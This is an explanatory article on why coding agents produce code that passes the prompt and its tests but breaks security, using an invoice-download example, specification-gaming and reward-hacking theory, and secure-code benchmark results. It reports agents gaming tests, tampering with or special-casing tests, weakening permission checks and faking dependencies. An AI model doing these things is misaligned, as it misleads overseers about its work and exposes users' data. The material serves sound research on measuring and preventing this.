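# How coding assistants satisfy the prompt and the tests while breaking security

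## What a coding assistant is asked for and what security needs

A coding assistant is a program that uses a large language model to write or change software on request. The simplest assistants suggest the next few lines while a programmer types. A coding agent reads a code base (all the source files of a project), edits files, and runs commands and tests in a loop before returning the result. People usually judge that result by whether the software does what they asked and whether its tests pass. Software can meet both criteria and still be insecure, because security depends on what happens when somebody uses it in a way its makers did not plan for.

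Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) note in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* that almost any feature involves security decisions, such as how the code treats untrusted input and who may access which data. Users often leave these decisions unstated, so the agent makes them implicitly, and users who check that the feature works rarely read the code. Their example is a document importer that lets a specially crafted archive write files outside the import directory. It unpacks ordinary archives correctly, so users who try it only on those won't notice the flaw.

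### How the agent decides that it has finished

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) describes a coding agent as a language model plus tools, typically some for reading and editing code and one for running any command-line program. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how OpenAI's agent Codex connects the model to its tools. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then returns either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message, possibly after hundreds of tool calls.

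This machinery treats a test result like any other tool output in the prompt. The result matters because the model needs some way to judge that the work is complete. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives that judgement as the stop criterion for an ordinary request to its agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Best practices* therefore advises users to supply a check that returns pass or fail. Claude then does the work, runs the check, reads the result and repeats until the check passes. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists the likely steps for the request "fix the failing tests": run the test suite, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again.

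This is sensible advice, since an agent with a runnable check can catch many of its own mistakes without a human watching. But the agent also stops working once the check passes. OpenAI's *Prompting* describes a "goal mode" for Codex in which one text serves as both the starting prompt and the completion criteria. If the user leaves a security rule out of that text, the rule is missing from both the instruction and the definition of "done".

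### An invoice service

Suppose a company runs a small web service that stores invoices. Every invoice has an owner, and the company has one accountant. The access rules are:

| Caller | List | Read | Edit | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the invoice | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The company's accountant | yes | yes | no | no |
| Anyone else | no | no | no | no |

Enforcing the table takes two separate steps. Authentication establishes who the caller is, for example by checking a password. Authorisation decides whether that caller may perform the requested action on the requested object. Bob can log in with his own password and still have no right to read Alice's invoice.

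A developer now tells a coding agent to add a PDF download for invoices, and supplies an acceptance test, that is, a test that decides whether a requested feature counts as done. Acceptance tests usually exercise the intended use, and this one does:

```
test owner_can_download:
    session  = log_in("alice")
    response = session.get("/invoices/1041")   # Alice owns 1041
    assert response.status == 200              # 200 = success
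    assert response.body   == pdf_of(1041)
```

The two `assert` lines are the test oracle, the part of a test that fixes what the correct result is. The agent writes a handler, the function that answers requests to this address:

```
handle GET /invoices/{id}:
    user = current_user(request)
    if user is None:      return 401           # not logged in
    invoice = database.find(id)
    if invoice is None:   return 404           # no such invoice
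    return 200, pdf_of(invoice)
```

The test passes. The handler authenticates the caller and then serves every invoice to any user with an account. What it lacks is authorisation, which would take two more lines before the last one:

```
    if user != invoice.owner and user != accountant:
        return 403                             # refused
```

The handler passes the same test with or without these lines, so a pass doesn't show whether they are present.

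The missing lines enforce a security invariant: a rule that must hold for every request and every caller. Writing $\text{serves}(u,i)$ for "the service gives invoice $i$ to user $u$", the invariant for downloads is

$$\forall u, i:\quad \text{serves}(u,i) \;\Rightarrow\; u = \text{owner}(i)\ \lor\ u = \text{accountant}.$$

The acceptance test establishes only $\text{serves}(\text{Alice}, 1041)$, which holds both for a service that respects the invariant and for one that has no ownership check.

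How bad the flaw is depends on the threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they can do and what needs protection from them. If the only attacker is an outsider without an account, the handler is adequate because it refuses all their requests. But the threat model could also include Mallory, who has an ordinary account and wants the amounts and bank details on other people's invoices. She logs in, opens her own invoice, number 1042, and changes the number in the address to 1041, then 1040, and so on. This is an abuse path, a sequence of inputs or requests that nobody meant the feature to serve and that an attacker can use. Each of her requests has the same form as Alice's in the acceptance test.

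Security practitioners class such flaws as broken access control, which means that authorisation is missing, wrong or applied at the wrong moment. It is the first entry in the 2025 edition of the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of critical risks to web applications, according to eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released*. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), hosted by the American organisation MITRE, is a finer classification that numbers types of software and hardware weakness. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A01:2025* lists the CWE entries that fall under broken access control. Researchers who test generated code commonly use CWE numbers to state which kinds of flaw they looked for.

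### Two kinds of test and one combined score

The acceptance test above is a functional test, which checks that the code does what the developer requested. A security test attempts an attack and checks that it fails. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) illustrates the difference with a function that writes log entries. The functional test supplies the text "Hello, World!" and checks the entry's format, while a security test would supply hostile input and check whether it triggers a particular CWE weakness. For the invoice service, a security test would log in as Mallory, request invoice 1041 and check that the service refuses with a 403.

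Security tests alone make a poor measure of success. As Wu and colleagues point out, an attempt that implements nothing passes every one of them. A download handler that refuses everybody is perfectly safe from Mallory and useless to Alice. Their headline figure is therefore the joint pass rate, the share of tasks on which the code passes both kinds of test:

$$\text{joint pass rate} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \mathbf{1}\{F_t = 1 \,\land\, S_t = 1\}$$

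Here $T$ is the set of tasks, $F_t$ equals 1 if the code for task $t$ passes its functional tests, and $S_t$ equals 1 if it passes its security tests. Both the agent's handler and the one that refuses everybody would fail on this measure. Even the joint rate somewhat overstates the code's security. A failed security test proves that a vulnerability exists, but code that passes may still be open to attacks that the test's writer didn't try. For this reason, *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* treats such tests as an upper bound on security.

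### Specification gaming

AI researchers had encountered the general problem well before coding agents existed. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article for the AI company DeepMind, defines specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, from a robot-control task with Lego blocks, the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the learning agent for the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking the block up and placing it was hard, and the agent instead flipped it over, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward.

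The stacked blocks are the true objective, which people want, and the height of the bottom face is a proxy objective, which they measure and optimise instead. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* applies the same distinction to reward functions and warns that optimising a learned proxy can be dangerous, for instance because the proxy might overlook side effects. For a coding agent, the proxy is usually a set of passing tests, and the true objective is code that works and is secure. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes the failure in which "a system satisfies the check rather than the property".

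Gaming is usually called "reward hacking" when the objective is a training reward, though usage varies. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that some writers restrict the term to training, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation, including by a finished model in use. The paper counts an action as gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly, regardless of what the model knew or wanted.

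Krakovna and colleagues trace gaming to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. A better specification of the Lego task would add that the red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and that the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are easy to miss until one has seen the flipped block, and so is the ownership rule for invoices until one has seen it broken. Krakovna and colleagues write that many false assumptions behind a specification are details that "simply never occurred to the designer". In one of their examples, the designers of a traffic-routing system assume that the infrastructure has no security vulnerabilities.

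They also expect the problem to grow with ability, since a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. It is less clear that this applies to the invoice handler, because leaving out a check takes no ingenuity.

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) report an experiment with coding agents in which the proxy diverged from the true objective, though the task did not involve security. They gave two versions of GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, a working data table for web pages and told them to rebuild it in another framework as a reusable library. A suite of 222 tests compared the copy's behaviour with the original's. Because a library does nothing until a program uses it, the tests ran against a small demonstration page.

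In six runs, agents without access to the tests delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. In twelve further runs, the agents could run the suite and see the names of the tests that failed, but not the test code. Eleven of the twelve did so and passed 221 or 222 tests. But in seven of those eleven runs, the agent had written at least one of four audited functions, such as sorting or column resizing, directly into the demonstration page, and the library's own version was unused or missing. To confirm this, the researchers disabled the library's resizing code in one of the seven runs, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they did the same in a run whose page did use the library, 12 of the 29 failed.

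The experiment covered one task, two agents and 18 runs, so it shows that the effect exists but not how common it is, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. The task description demanded reusable building blocks in every run, so the agents that neglected the library neglected a written requirement. This is worrying for security because a security rule may not be written down at all. The rule that only the owner and the accountant may download an invoice, for example, appears in neither the developer's request nor the acceptance test.

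### Omission, weakening and test tampering

Code that passes its tests and breaks a security invariant can get there in three ways, which differ in how much the agent has to do. Omission means leaving out a protection that nobody stated. Weakening means removing or loosening a protection that already exists. Test tampering means altering the tests, or writing code that treats the test cases as special. In the invoice service, one changed line is enough for each (a minus sign marks a line that the agent removes, a plus sign one that it adds):

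```
omission:        + return 200, pdf_of(invoice)     # no ownership check above it

weakening:       - if user != invoice.owner: return 403
                 + if user is None:          return 403

test tampering:  - assert response.status == 403   # Mallory requests 1041
                 + assert response.status == 200
```

The weakening example could arise innocently. Suppose the existing handler allows only the owner to download an invoice, and the developer adds a test in which the accountant downloads one. The test fails with a 403. The correct fix is to allow the accountant too, but allowing every logged-in user also makes the test pass and takes less code.

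Tampering doesn't require editing the test file. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built a setting in which a model gets a programming problem with one test that expects a wrong answer. The model sees the expected and actual outputs after each attempt, and by default it can decline to submit anything. The researchers count it as gaming if the model submits a program that passes every test, including the wrong one. The obvious way to do that is to check for the faulty test's input and return the answer it expects. An agent could do the same with the invoice service by writing a handler that refuses only Mallory, by name.

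Krakovna and colleagues discuss a related danger, reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the stored representation of its own objective. One of the hypothetical systems they described in 2020 hijacks the computer it runs on to set its own reward. A coding agent could do something similar just by editing the tests, which are often files in the same project as the code, if it has permission to edit both.

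The three also differ in what the agent gains. Tampering with a test turns a failing result into a passing one, and so does weakening a check that caused the failure. Omitting the ownership check doesn't improve the test result, because the handler would have scored just as well with it; at most, the omission saves the agent two lines of code. Partly for this reason, researchers disagree about whether omission counts as "gaming". *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) applies the term even to an agent that faithfully follows a faulty test. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, use a separate term, "specification satisficing", for an agent that considers an option that meets a stated requirement and then settles for one that doesn't.

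## Why passing tests does not show that code is secure

The ownership rule for invoices covers every user and every invoice, while the acceptance test covers only Alice and invoice 1041. Some notation makes the gap exact. A test suite is a finite list of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each with an oracle that accepts or rejects what the program does on that input. Writing $c(x)$ for the behaviour of code $c$ on input $x$, the proxy is

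$$R(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the oracle for } x_k \text{ accepts } c(x_k) \text{ for every } k = 1, \dots, n \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A security invariant must hold for every sequence of requests that any caller could send. Suppose the invoice service has 5,000 invoices and 1,000 accounts, one of which belongs to an accountant who owns no invoices. There are 5 million pairs of a caller and an invoice. Only the invoice's owner and the accountant should be able to download each invoice, so the service should allow 10,000 of these pairs and refuse the other 4,990,000. The acceptance test checks one of the allowed pairs and none of those that should be refused.

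If a test suite leaves out even one forbidden request, some insecure program passes the suite. If a secure program passes, adding a line that grants exactly that request changes no test result but breaks the invariant. This only proves that such programs exist, and hardly anyone would add that line by accident. Leaving out the whole ownership check, as the agent did, is a much easier mistake.

### Rules about one run and rules about several

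How much a test can reveal depends partly on the kind of rule. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, model one run of a system as a trace, a sequence of states, and the system itself as the set of all its traces. A safety property is a rule that forbids some "bad thing" which an observer can detect in finite time and which nothing later can undo. Formally, $S$ is a safety property if every infinite trace $t$ outside $S$ has a finite beginning $m$ that no continuation can rescue:

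$$t \notin S \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, m \le t \text{ (finite)}\ \ \forall\, t' \ge m:\ t' \notin S.$$

Access control is one of their examples, and the bad thing is an operation by someone who has no right to perform it. Their definition checks each operation against the rights in force just before it, so a service must refuse a user whose access has just ended, even if an earlier check let that user through. Rules about order, such as "no writing to the network after reading a file", can also be safety properties. For invoices, the corresponding rule is that no PDF leaves the service until the ownership check has succeeded. A handler that emails the PDF before checking who asked for it breaks this rule even if it contains all the necessary code, and refusing the request afterwards doesn't undo the email.

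Testing is well suited to safety properties, which say that something must never happen, because a single run can reveal a violation. For example, if Mallory must never receive Alice's invoice, one run in which Mallory receives it shows that the code breaks the rule. However, runs without a violation never prove that the code always follows the rule.

Rules about secrecy can be harder to test. The repaired handler from the previous section returns 404 if an invoice doesn't exist and 403 if it exists but belongs to someone else. Each response is correct on its own, and Mallory never receives an invoice she shouldn't. But she can request invoice numbers in sequence, note which ones return 403, and estimate how many invoices the company issues. Detecting this leak requires comparing two runs, one with invoice 1041 in the database and one without it. If the same request from Mallory gets different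 responses in the two runs, she can tell whether the invoice exists.

Clarkson and Schneider call rules of this wider kind hyperproperties. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, that is, a set of permitted systems, so it can constrain how runs relate to one another. The best-known example is noninterference, which requires that the commands of users with high clearance not affect what users with low clearance observe. Finkbeiner (2025) likewise explains in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* that examining executions individually is not enough to judge whether a system meets information-flow requirements.

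Some hyperproperties are still within reach of tests. Clarkson and Schneider define k-safety as the class of rules that a set of at most $k$ finite runs can refute, and they prove that checking such a rule is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property on $k$ copies of the system side by side. For the invoice service, a tester could start two copies with different databases, send Mallory's request to both and assert that the answers match. Two ordinary tests would also do, if their author had the comparison in mind and demanded a 404 in both cases. (The security test described earlier, which expects a 403, would reject that more discreet handler.)

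For some other secrecy rules, no finite set of test runs can show a violation. Generalised noninterference, a version of noninterference for systems whose behaviour is not fully determined by their inputs, requires that for any two runs there is a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other. A tester who hasn't seen that third run can't conclude that it is impossible.

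### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test for whether optimising a proxy could do damage. A policy $\pi$ is a rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and $J_i(\pi)$ is the expected total reward that it earns under reward function $i$. Two reward functions form a hackable pair if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

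$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If function 1 is the proxy and function 2 is the true objective, this means some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true objective.

Let $V(c) = 1$ if code $c$ works and respects the invariant, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the developer adds a cosmetic test that requires the downloaded file to be named "invoice-1041.pdf", though no user cares about the name.

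| Handler | Owner can download | File name | Proxy $R$ | True objective $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no ownership check, expected name | pass | pass | 1 | 0 |
| B: ownership check, file named "1041.pdf" | pass | fail | 0 | 1 |

Switching from "always submit B" to "always submit A" raises the proxy from 0 to 1 and lowers the true objective from 1 to 0. The proxy and the true objective are therefore a hackable pair, and a developer who chooses between the handlers by test results will choose A, the insecure one.

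Without the file-name test, both handlers pass. The definition of hackability requires a strict reversal, so a tie doesn't count. The proxy is therefore unhackable between these two submissions, but it also can't distinguish them.

This reassurance does not hold when the agent's output is random, as a language model's usually is. A policy that submits B half the time and broken code the other half scores 0.5 on both measures, while a policy that always submits A scores 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true objective. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all randomised policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both functions rank the policies identically or one function is constant.

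They use a cleaning robot to show which omissions are harmless when the robot's choices are not random. Its owner values three clean rooms equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it omits the kitchen. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Roughly, a proxy can omit things if together they matter no more than any single thing it includes. A test suite that checks a file name but not the privacy of everyone's bank details fails that condition, because the privacy matters far more than the file name.

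Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking as a policy optimised for the proxy earning less true reward than some base policy did. The choice of definition matters when an agent omits security. Suppose an improved agent produces working code on 90% of tasks, up from 50%, and code that is both working and secure on 25%, up from 20%. The true reward has risen, so no hacking has occurred under the second definition, even though the share of tasks that end in working but insecure code has gone from 30% to 65%.

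### What choosing by test results does to the share of secure code

Figures like 90% and 25% are realistic, since Wu and colleagues measured rates of about that size for several agents. If 90% of attempts pass the functional tests and 25% are both functional and secure, then

$$P(\text{secure} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{0.25}{0.90} \approx 0.28.$$

Out of 100 attempts, 25 work and are secure, 65 work but are insecure, and 10 fail. The tests remove only the 10 that fail, so the developer is left with 90 attempts, 65 of which are insecure.

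An obvious idea is to ask for more attempts. Suppose the developer draws $N$ independent attempts and keeps a random one of those that pass. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact probability that this procedure delivers a correct result:

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right).$$

Here $s$ is the probability that the tests accept an attempt, and $a$ is the probability that an attempt is both accepted and correct. Counting only secure, working code as correct, $a = 0.25$ and $s = 0.90$. The probability of ending up with a correct handler is 25% with one attempt, 27.5% with two, and never more than 27.8% with any number. This small gain comes entirely from the higher chance that at least one attempt passes. Among the handlers the developer keeps, the secure share is $a/s$, about 28%, for every $N$. The tests accept secure and insecure handlers alike, so extra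 attempts don't change the expected ratio of 25 secure handlers to 65 insecure ones among those that pass.

If each attempt independently has a 25% chance of being both functional and secure, the chance that at least one of ten attempts is both is $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or about 94%. *MACGen* (2026), a paper on generating secure code with several cooperating agents, reports a similar measure, which counts a success if any of $k$ attempts meets both criteria. To benefit, a developer has to identify the secure attempt, and functional tests don't provide a way to do that.

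Both calculations assume independent attempts at equally hard tasks, but real tasks vary in difficulty. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average problem in a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time. If the problems were equally hard, ten tries would give a 96% chance of at least one correct answer. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. The 94% above is probably too optimistic for the same reason.

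The 28% could also change. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities. They resampled solutions to short programming problems until one passed a limited set of tests, then ran it on a much larger set. The share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts allowed. Models solved the easy problems within a few tries, and on the hard ones that remained, wrong solutions were more likely to pass the limited tests. If the features that take an agent many attempts are also the ones it tends to leave insecure, resampling would lower the secure share.

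Stroebl and colleagues also included a penalty for accepting wrong solutions. When that penalty was four times the benefit of a correct solution, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even with free computing. They suggest that the ratio of penalty to benefit could be much higher than 1 where security matters. With the invoice figures, if a secure handler is worth 1 and an insecure one carries a penalty of $k$, a passing handler that nobody reviews has an expected value of $0.28 - 0.72k$, which is negative when $k$ exceeds about 0.38.

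An agent that revises its code after each failure isn't drawing independent samples, so the formula does not apply to it directly. The share of secure code could be lower, since some revisions may weaken a permission check.

### Which variants of Goodhart's law fit

The popular form of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind it. In their basic model, a "regulator" can't act on the goal directly, so it accepts everything that reaches a threshold on a metric. A developer who accepts any code that passes the tests is in the same position.

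Omission is closest to the regressional variant, in which the metric equals the goal plus noise, so that selecting for a high metric also selects for lucky noise. But a missing ownership check isn't noise, since it belongs to a part of the goal that the tests never measured. Manheim and Garrabrant have a subtype for this, the ignored additional cause. One of its models is

$$\text{Goal} \sim \text{normal}(X + \text{Metric},\ \sigma^2),$$

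where $X$ is a factor that the metric leaves out. For the invoice handler, $X$ is security. Selecting on the tests improves the code on average and leaves $X$ wherever the agent's habits happened to put it.

The extremal variant fits badly. It describes selection that pushes into unusual cases where the old relation between metric and goal no longer holds, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to extrapolating beyond one's data. A pass/fail test suite has no extreme values to push towards, and the handler without an ownership check is about the most ordinary program that meets the request. The variant fits loosely if a team learned to trust passing tests when all its code came from its own programmers, who knew which users may read which data. But in that case the relation between passing tests and security broke because the assistant replaced those programmers as the author, which would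 have happened without any selection.

A coding agent that edits the tests after being told to make them pass is an example of what Manheim and Garrabrant call a "cobra effect", a form of adversarial Goodhart in which someone other than the regulator manipulates a metric in response to an incentive. The name comes from the story that colonial authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Test tampering also resembles what they call metric manipulation, in which someone sets the metric directly without advancing the goal, as when a teacher alters grades. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) reports a case in which the tests passed only because the agent had created a replacement for a dependency, a piece of outside software that the project needs. Manheim and Garrabrant class metric manipulation under the causal variant, which they reserve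 for the regulator's own actions.

The same incentive can lead a coding assistant to weaken an existing security check, which makes the code less secure than it was. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Omitting a check fits the weak form, and weakening an existing one fits the strong form. The paper's proof ties the difference to the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. A pass/fail score hardly has such a tail, so only the labels apply here, not the proof.

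Mallory fits none of the variants. The adversarial ones involve people who influence what the regulator measures or selects, but she touches neither the code nor the tests. She exploits the gap after the developer has shipped the handler. She would fit an adversarial variant if she published sample code that passes the usual tests but contains a vulnerability, hoping that agents copy it.

### Why an attacker makes the gap worse

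Ordinary measurement error does harm in proportion to how often it comes up. Let $D$ be the distribution of requests in normal use, and let $b(x) = 1$ if request $x$ breaks the invariant. Normal users run into the flaw at the rate on the left, while an attacker who searches well enough obtains the value on the right:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\,b(x)\,] \qquad\text{against}\qquad \max_{x \in X}\, b(x).$$

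For handler A, the left-hand value is close to zero because people follow links to their own invoices, but the right-hand value is 1, which Mallory reaches by changing a digit in an address.

Tests modelled on normal use rarely cover forbidden requests. Of all possible pairs of caller and invoice, 99.8% are forbidden, but nearly all real requests come from the remaining 0.2%, as do tests that a developer derives from the feature's description. If a flaw affected one normal request in a million, a suite of 1,000 tests drawn from normal traffic would miss it 99.9% of the time. That would be tolerable for a display bug, but an attacker who finds a security flaw can trigger it as often as she likes until somebody fixes it.

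An attacker needs only one insecure handler, so the secure handlers in an application don't make up for it. If an application has five handlers, each with an independent 28% chance of being secure, the chance that all five are secure is about 0.2%. Independence is unrealistic because one agent is likely to repeat its mistakes, but even if the mistakes were perfectly correlated, the chance would be only 28%.

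### How far better tests help

Better tests are enough to catch a flaw like the one in handler A. A single test in which Mallory requests invoice 1041 would fail. That test covers only one of the 4,990,000 forbidden pairs, but a handler with no ownership check gets all of them wrong, so testing almost any pair would expose the flaw.

The selection calculation shows how much this is worth. Let $d$ be the share of working but insecure attempts that the security tests reject, and assume that they reject no secure ones. Then

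$$P(\text{secure} \mid \text{passes all tests}) = \frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.65\,(1-d)}.$$

| Share of insecure attempts rejected, $d$ | Secure share of what passes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 28% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 90% | 79% |
| 99% | 97% |

No number of extra attempts could show that code is secure if functional tests are the only check. This agrees with the conclusion of Stroebl and colleagues, who call for highly accurate verifiers.

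Nobody knows $d$, because a developer can count the attacks that the tests catch but not those that no one thought of. Benchmarks have the same problem because they detect vulnerabilities with exploits written in advance, each aimed at an expected weakness, as *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* explains. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward hacking in coding agents, uses tests that the agent never sees to represent the true objective. Hiding the tests stops an agent from tailoring its code to them. But a hidden suite is still finite, and it doesn't check whether the code resists Mallory unless at least one of its tests attempts an attack she would make.

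Random inputs catch some of these flaws. A test that draws the caller and the invoice at random from all 5 million pairs will almost immediately expose a missing ownership check or a handler that refuses only Mallory by name. Random tests are more likely to miss narrower flaws. If the check goes wrong for a single invoice, perhaps because its owner field is empty, 1,000 random draws will miss the fault about 82% of the time. An attacker who suspects that empty fields cause trouble would try those first.

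Clarkson and Schneider note that one can prove safety properties with an invariance argument, which shows that the rule holds at the start and that every step of the program preserves it. This alternative to testing covers all 5 million pairs at once, within whatever model of the system the proof uses. Like a test, though, a proof needs the rule as an input. If nobody has written down that the accountant may read every invoice and other colleagues may not, neither a proof nor a test can establish whether a handler that lets the whole office read them is wrong.

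## Requests that describe only the function

Researchers use old vulnerabilities to measure how often an agent supplies a rule that the request leaves out, such as the ownership rule for invoices, because they already know the missing rule. They take a flaw that was found and fixed in a real project, delete the code around it, and ask an agent to write that code again from a description of its function. Hidden functional tests then check the feature, and hidden security tests try the old attack. Code that works but lets the attack through counts as a case of omission.

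### The benchmarks that came first

In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked models to write complete backends, the server side of web applications, from scratch. They combined 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks, and ran expert-written attacks against the finished backends. The best model wrote a correct and secure backend on 35% of the tasks, and the attacks succeeded against about half of the backends that worked.

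Agents often extend an existing project instead of starting an empty one. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of work with SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests in 100 Python projects. (Vibe coding means telling an agent what the software should do and barely reading the code that comes back.) To make each task, they took a change that had fixed a vulnerability, went back to the version before it, and deleted the whole affected feature. The reference solutions average 175 lines. Claude 4 Sonnet, running in a program called SWE-agent, wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks, the highest share of any combination of model and program, but its code was both working and secure for only 11.8%. Gemini 3 Pro wrote working and secure code for slightly more tasks, 12.9%, although its code worked far less often.

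Zhao and colleagues also had to repair many of their security tests, which would otherwise have counted some secure code as insecure. Five engineers found that 6.5% of the tests depended on how the original developers had written the fix, and that another 44% might reject some secure solutions written differently.

The code just before a fix may be years newer than the flaw, so *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent the code from just before a developer introduced the flaw, along with a description of what the developer wanted to add. To find that point, the researchers searched each project's history for changes that might have introduced the flaw, and kept only the cases where a known exploit worked after the change but not just before it. This check and further filtering reduced 4,993 recorded vulnerabilities to 105 tasks, all about memory errors in C and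 C++. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-agent, wrote working code for 46.7% of the tasks and code that was both correct and secure for 23.8%. The second figure may be slightly too low, because any new warning from an automatic code scanner also disqualified a solution. When the researchers checked 120 flagged programs by hand, about half of the warnings were false alarms.

### How LSCBench checks its own tests

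The benchmark of Wu and colleagues, LSCBench for short, covers more ground than these three. It has 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages, 115 of them from public records and 35 from Java applications that security experts modelled on flaws in their own companies' code. Each vulnerability gives rise to three tasks, which differ in how much code the agent has to write:

| Scope | What the researchers remove | Average lines removed |
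|---|---|---|
| Function | The functions that the security fix changed | 155 |
| File | The whole files that contain them | 1,782 |
| Repository | The project's source code, or a large part of it | 4,120 |

It is hard to describe the missing code completely without revealing the security risk. A language model, Qwen3.8-Max, drafted each specification from the vulnerable project without access to the fix, because a writer who knows the fix tends to leak it. In a second run, the same model was given the fix and rewrote every clause that revealed it or required the vulnerable design. Five security experts then reviewed every clause. One specification, for a service that attaches disks to a server, gives the system command that the program must run but leaves open how to launch it, and the security of the result depends on that choice.

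Most of the public vulnerabilities came with security tests, but the experts found many of these unfit for grading because they searched the source code for a keyword or an error message and never tried an attack. One set of tests passed after someone added a single comment line, which has no effect on what a program does. An agent could have passed such a test by writing the right words without fixing the vulnerability. The experts rewrote the tests with the model's help, so each security test now attacks the running program and checks what happens.

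They then checked every task with submissions whose correct scores they knew in advance:

| Submission | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original code with the vulnerability | pass | fail |
| Original code with the fix | pass | pass |
| Vulnerable code with the fix pasted in as comments | not the point of this check | must fail |
| Nothing | fail | fail |

The check in the third row catches any remaining test that examines the code's text instead of the program's behavior. The check in the last row found eight faulty tasks out of 762. In most of them, the service could not start without the missing code, so no attack could succeed. The researchers dropped the affected vulnerabilities before they chose the final 150.

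### Working code is usually insecure

Six models each attempted all 450 tasks once. Five ran in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6-Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex. They could build and run the project but could not access the internet or ask the user questions.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code | Secure at all three scopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 12.0% |
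| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 2.0% |

Claude Fable 5 wrote working code for 410 tasks, and in 297 of those the attack still succeeded. The order of the top models means little, because with 450 tasks a rate near 25% has a standard error of about two points, and more in practice, since the tasks come in related groups of three. The gap between the functional and joint rates is much larger. Kimi-K3 has the highest functional rate and the lowest joint rate, so a developer who compared the six models on functional tests alone could easily pick the one that most often writes working but vulnerable code.

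The six models didn't all fail on the same tasks. At least one produced secure, working code for 198 tasks, and none did for the other 252. The best single model succeeded on 113. This gap suggests that one model could usefully review another's code, although Wu and colleagues caution that the 198 comes from picking the successful model for each task afterwards.

GPT-5.6-Sol's joint rate rose from 20.0% on single functions to 30.7% on repositories, even though the agent had more to write. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to follow the surrounding structure and repeat the original mistake, whereas an agent building a whole module chooses its own design. The joint rate fell from 22.7% to 16.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 24.7% to 22.0% for GLM-5.3, although Wu and colleagues describe it as flat or rising with scope for every model.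 Both models wrote working code much less often at the larger scope. Among working solutions, the secure share rose for five models and hardly changed for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Longer runs didn't make the code much more secure. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps per task and had the highest joint rate, while three models took about twice as many steps and secured fewer tasks. For most models, runs that ended in secure code were about as long as runs that ended in working but vulnerable code. The agents apparently made the choices that determined security while writing the code and seldom revisited them.

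### Local checks and unstated policies

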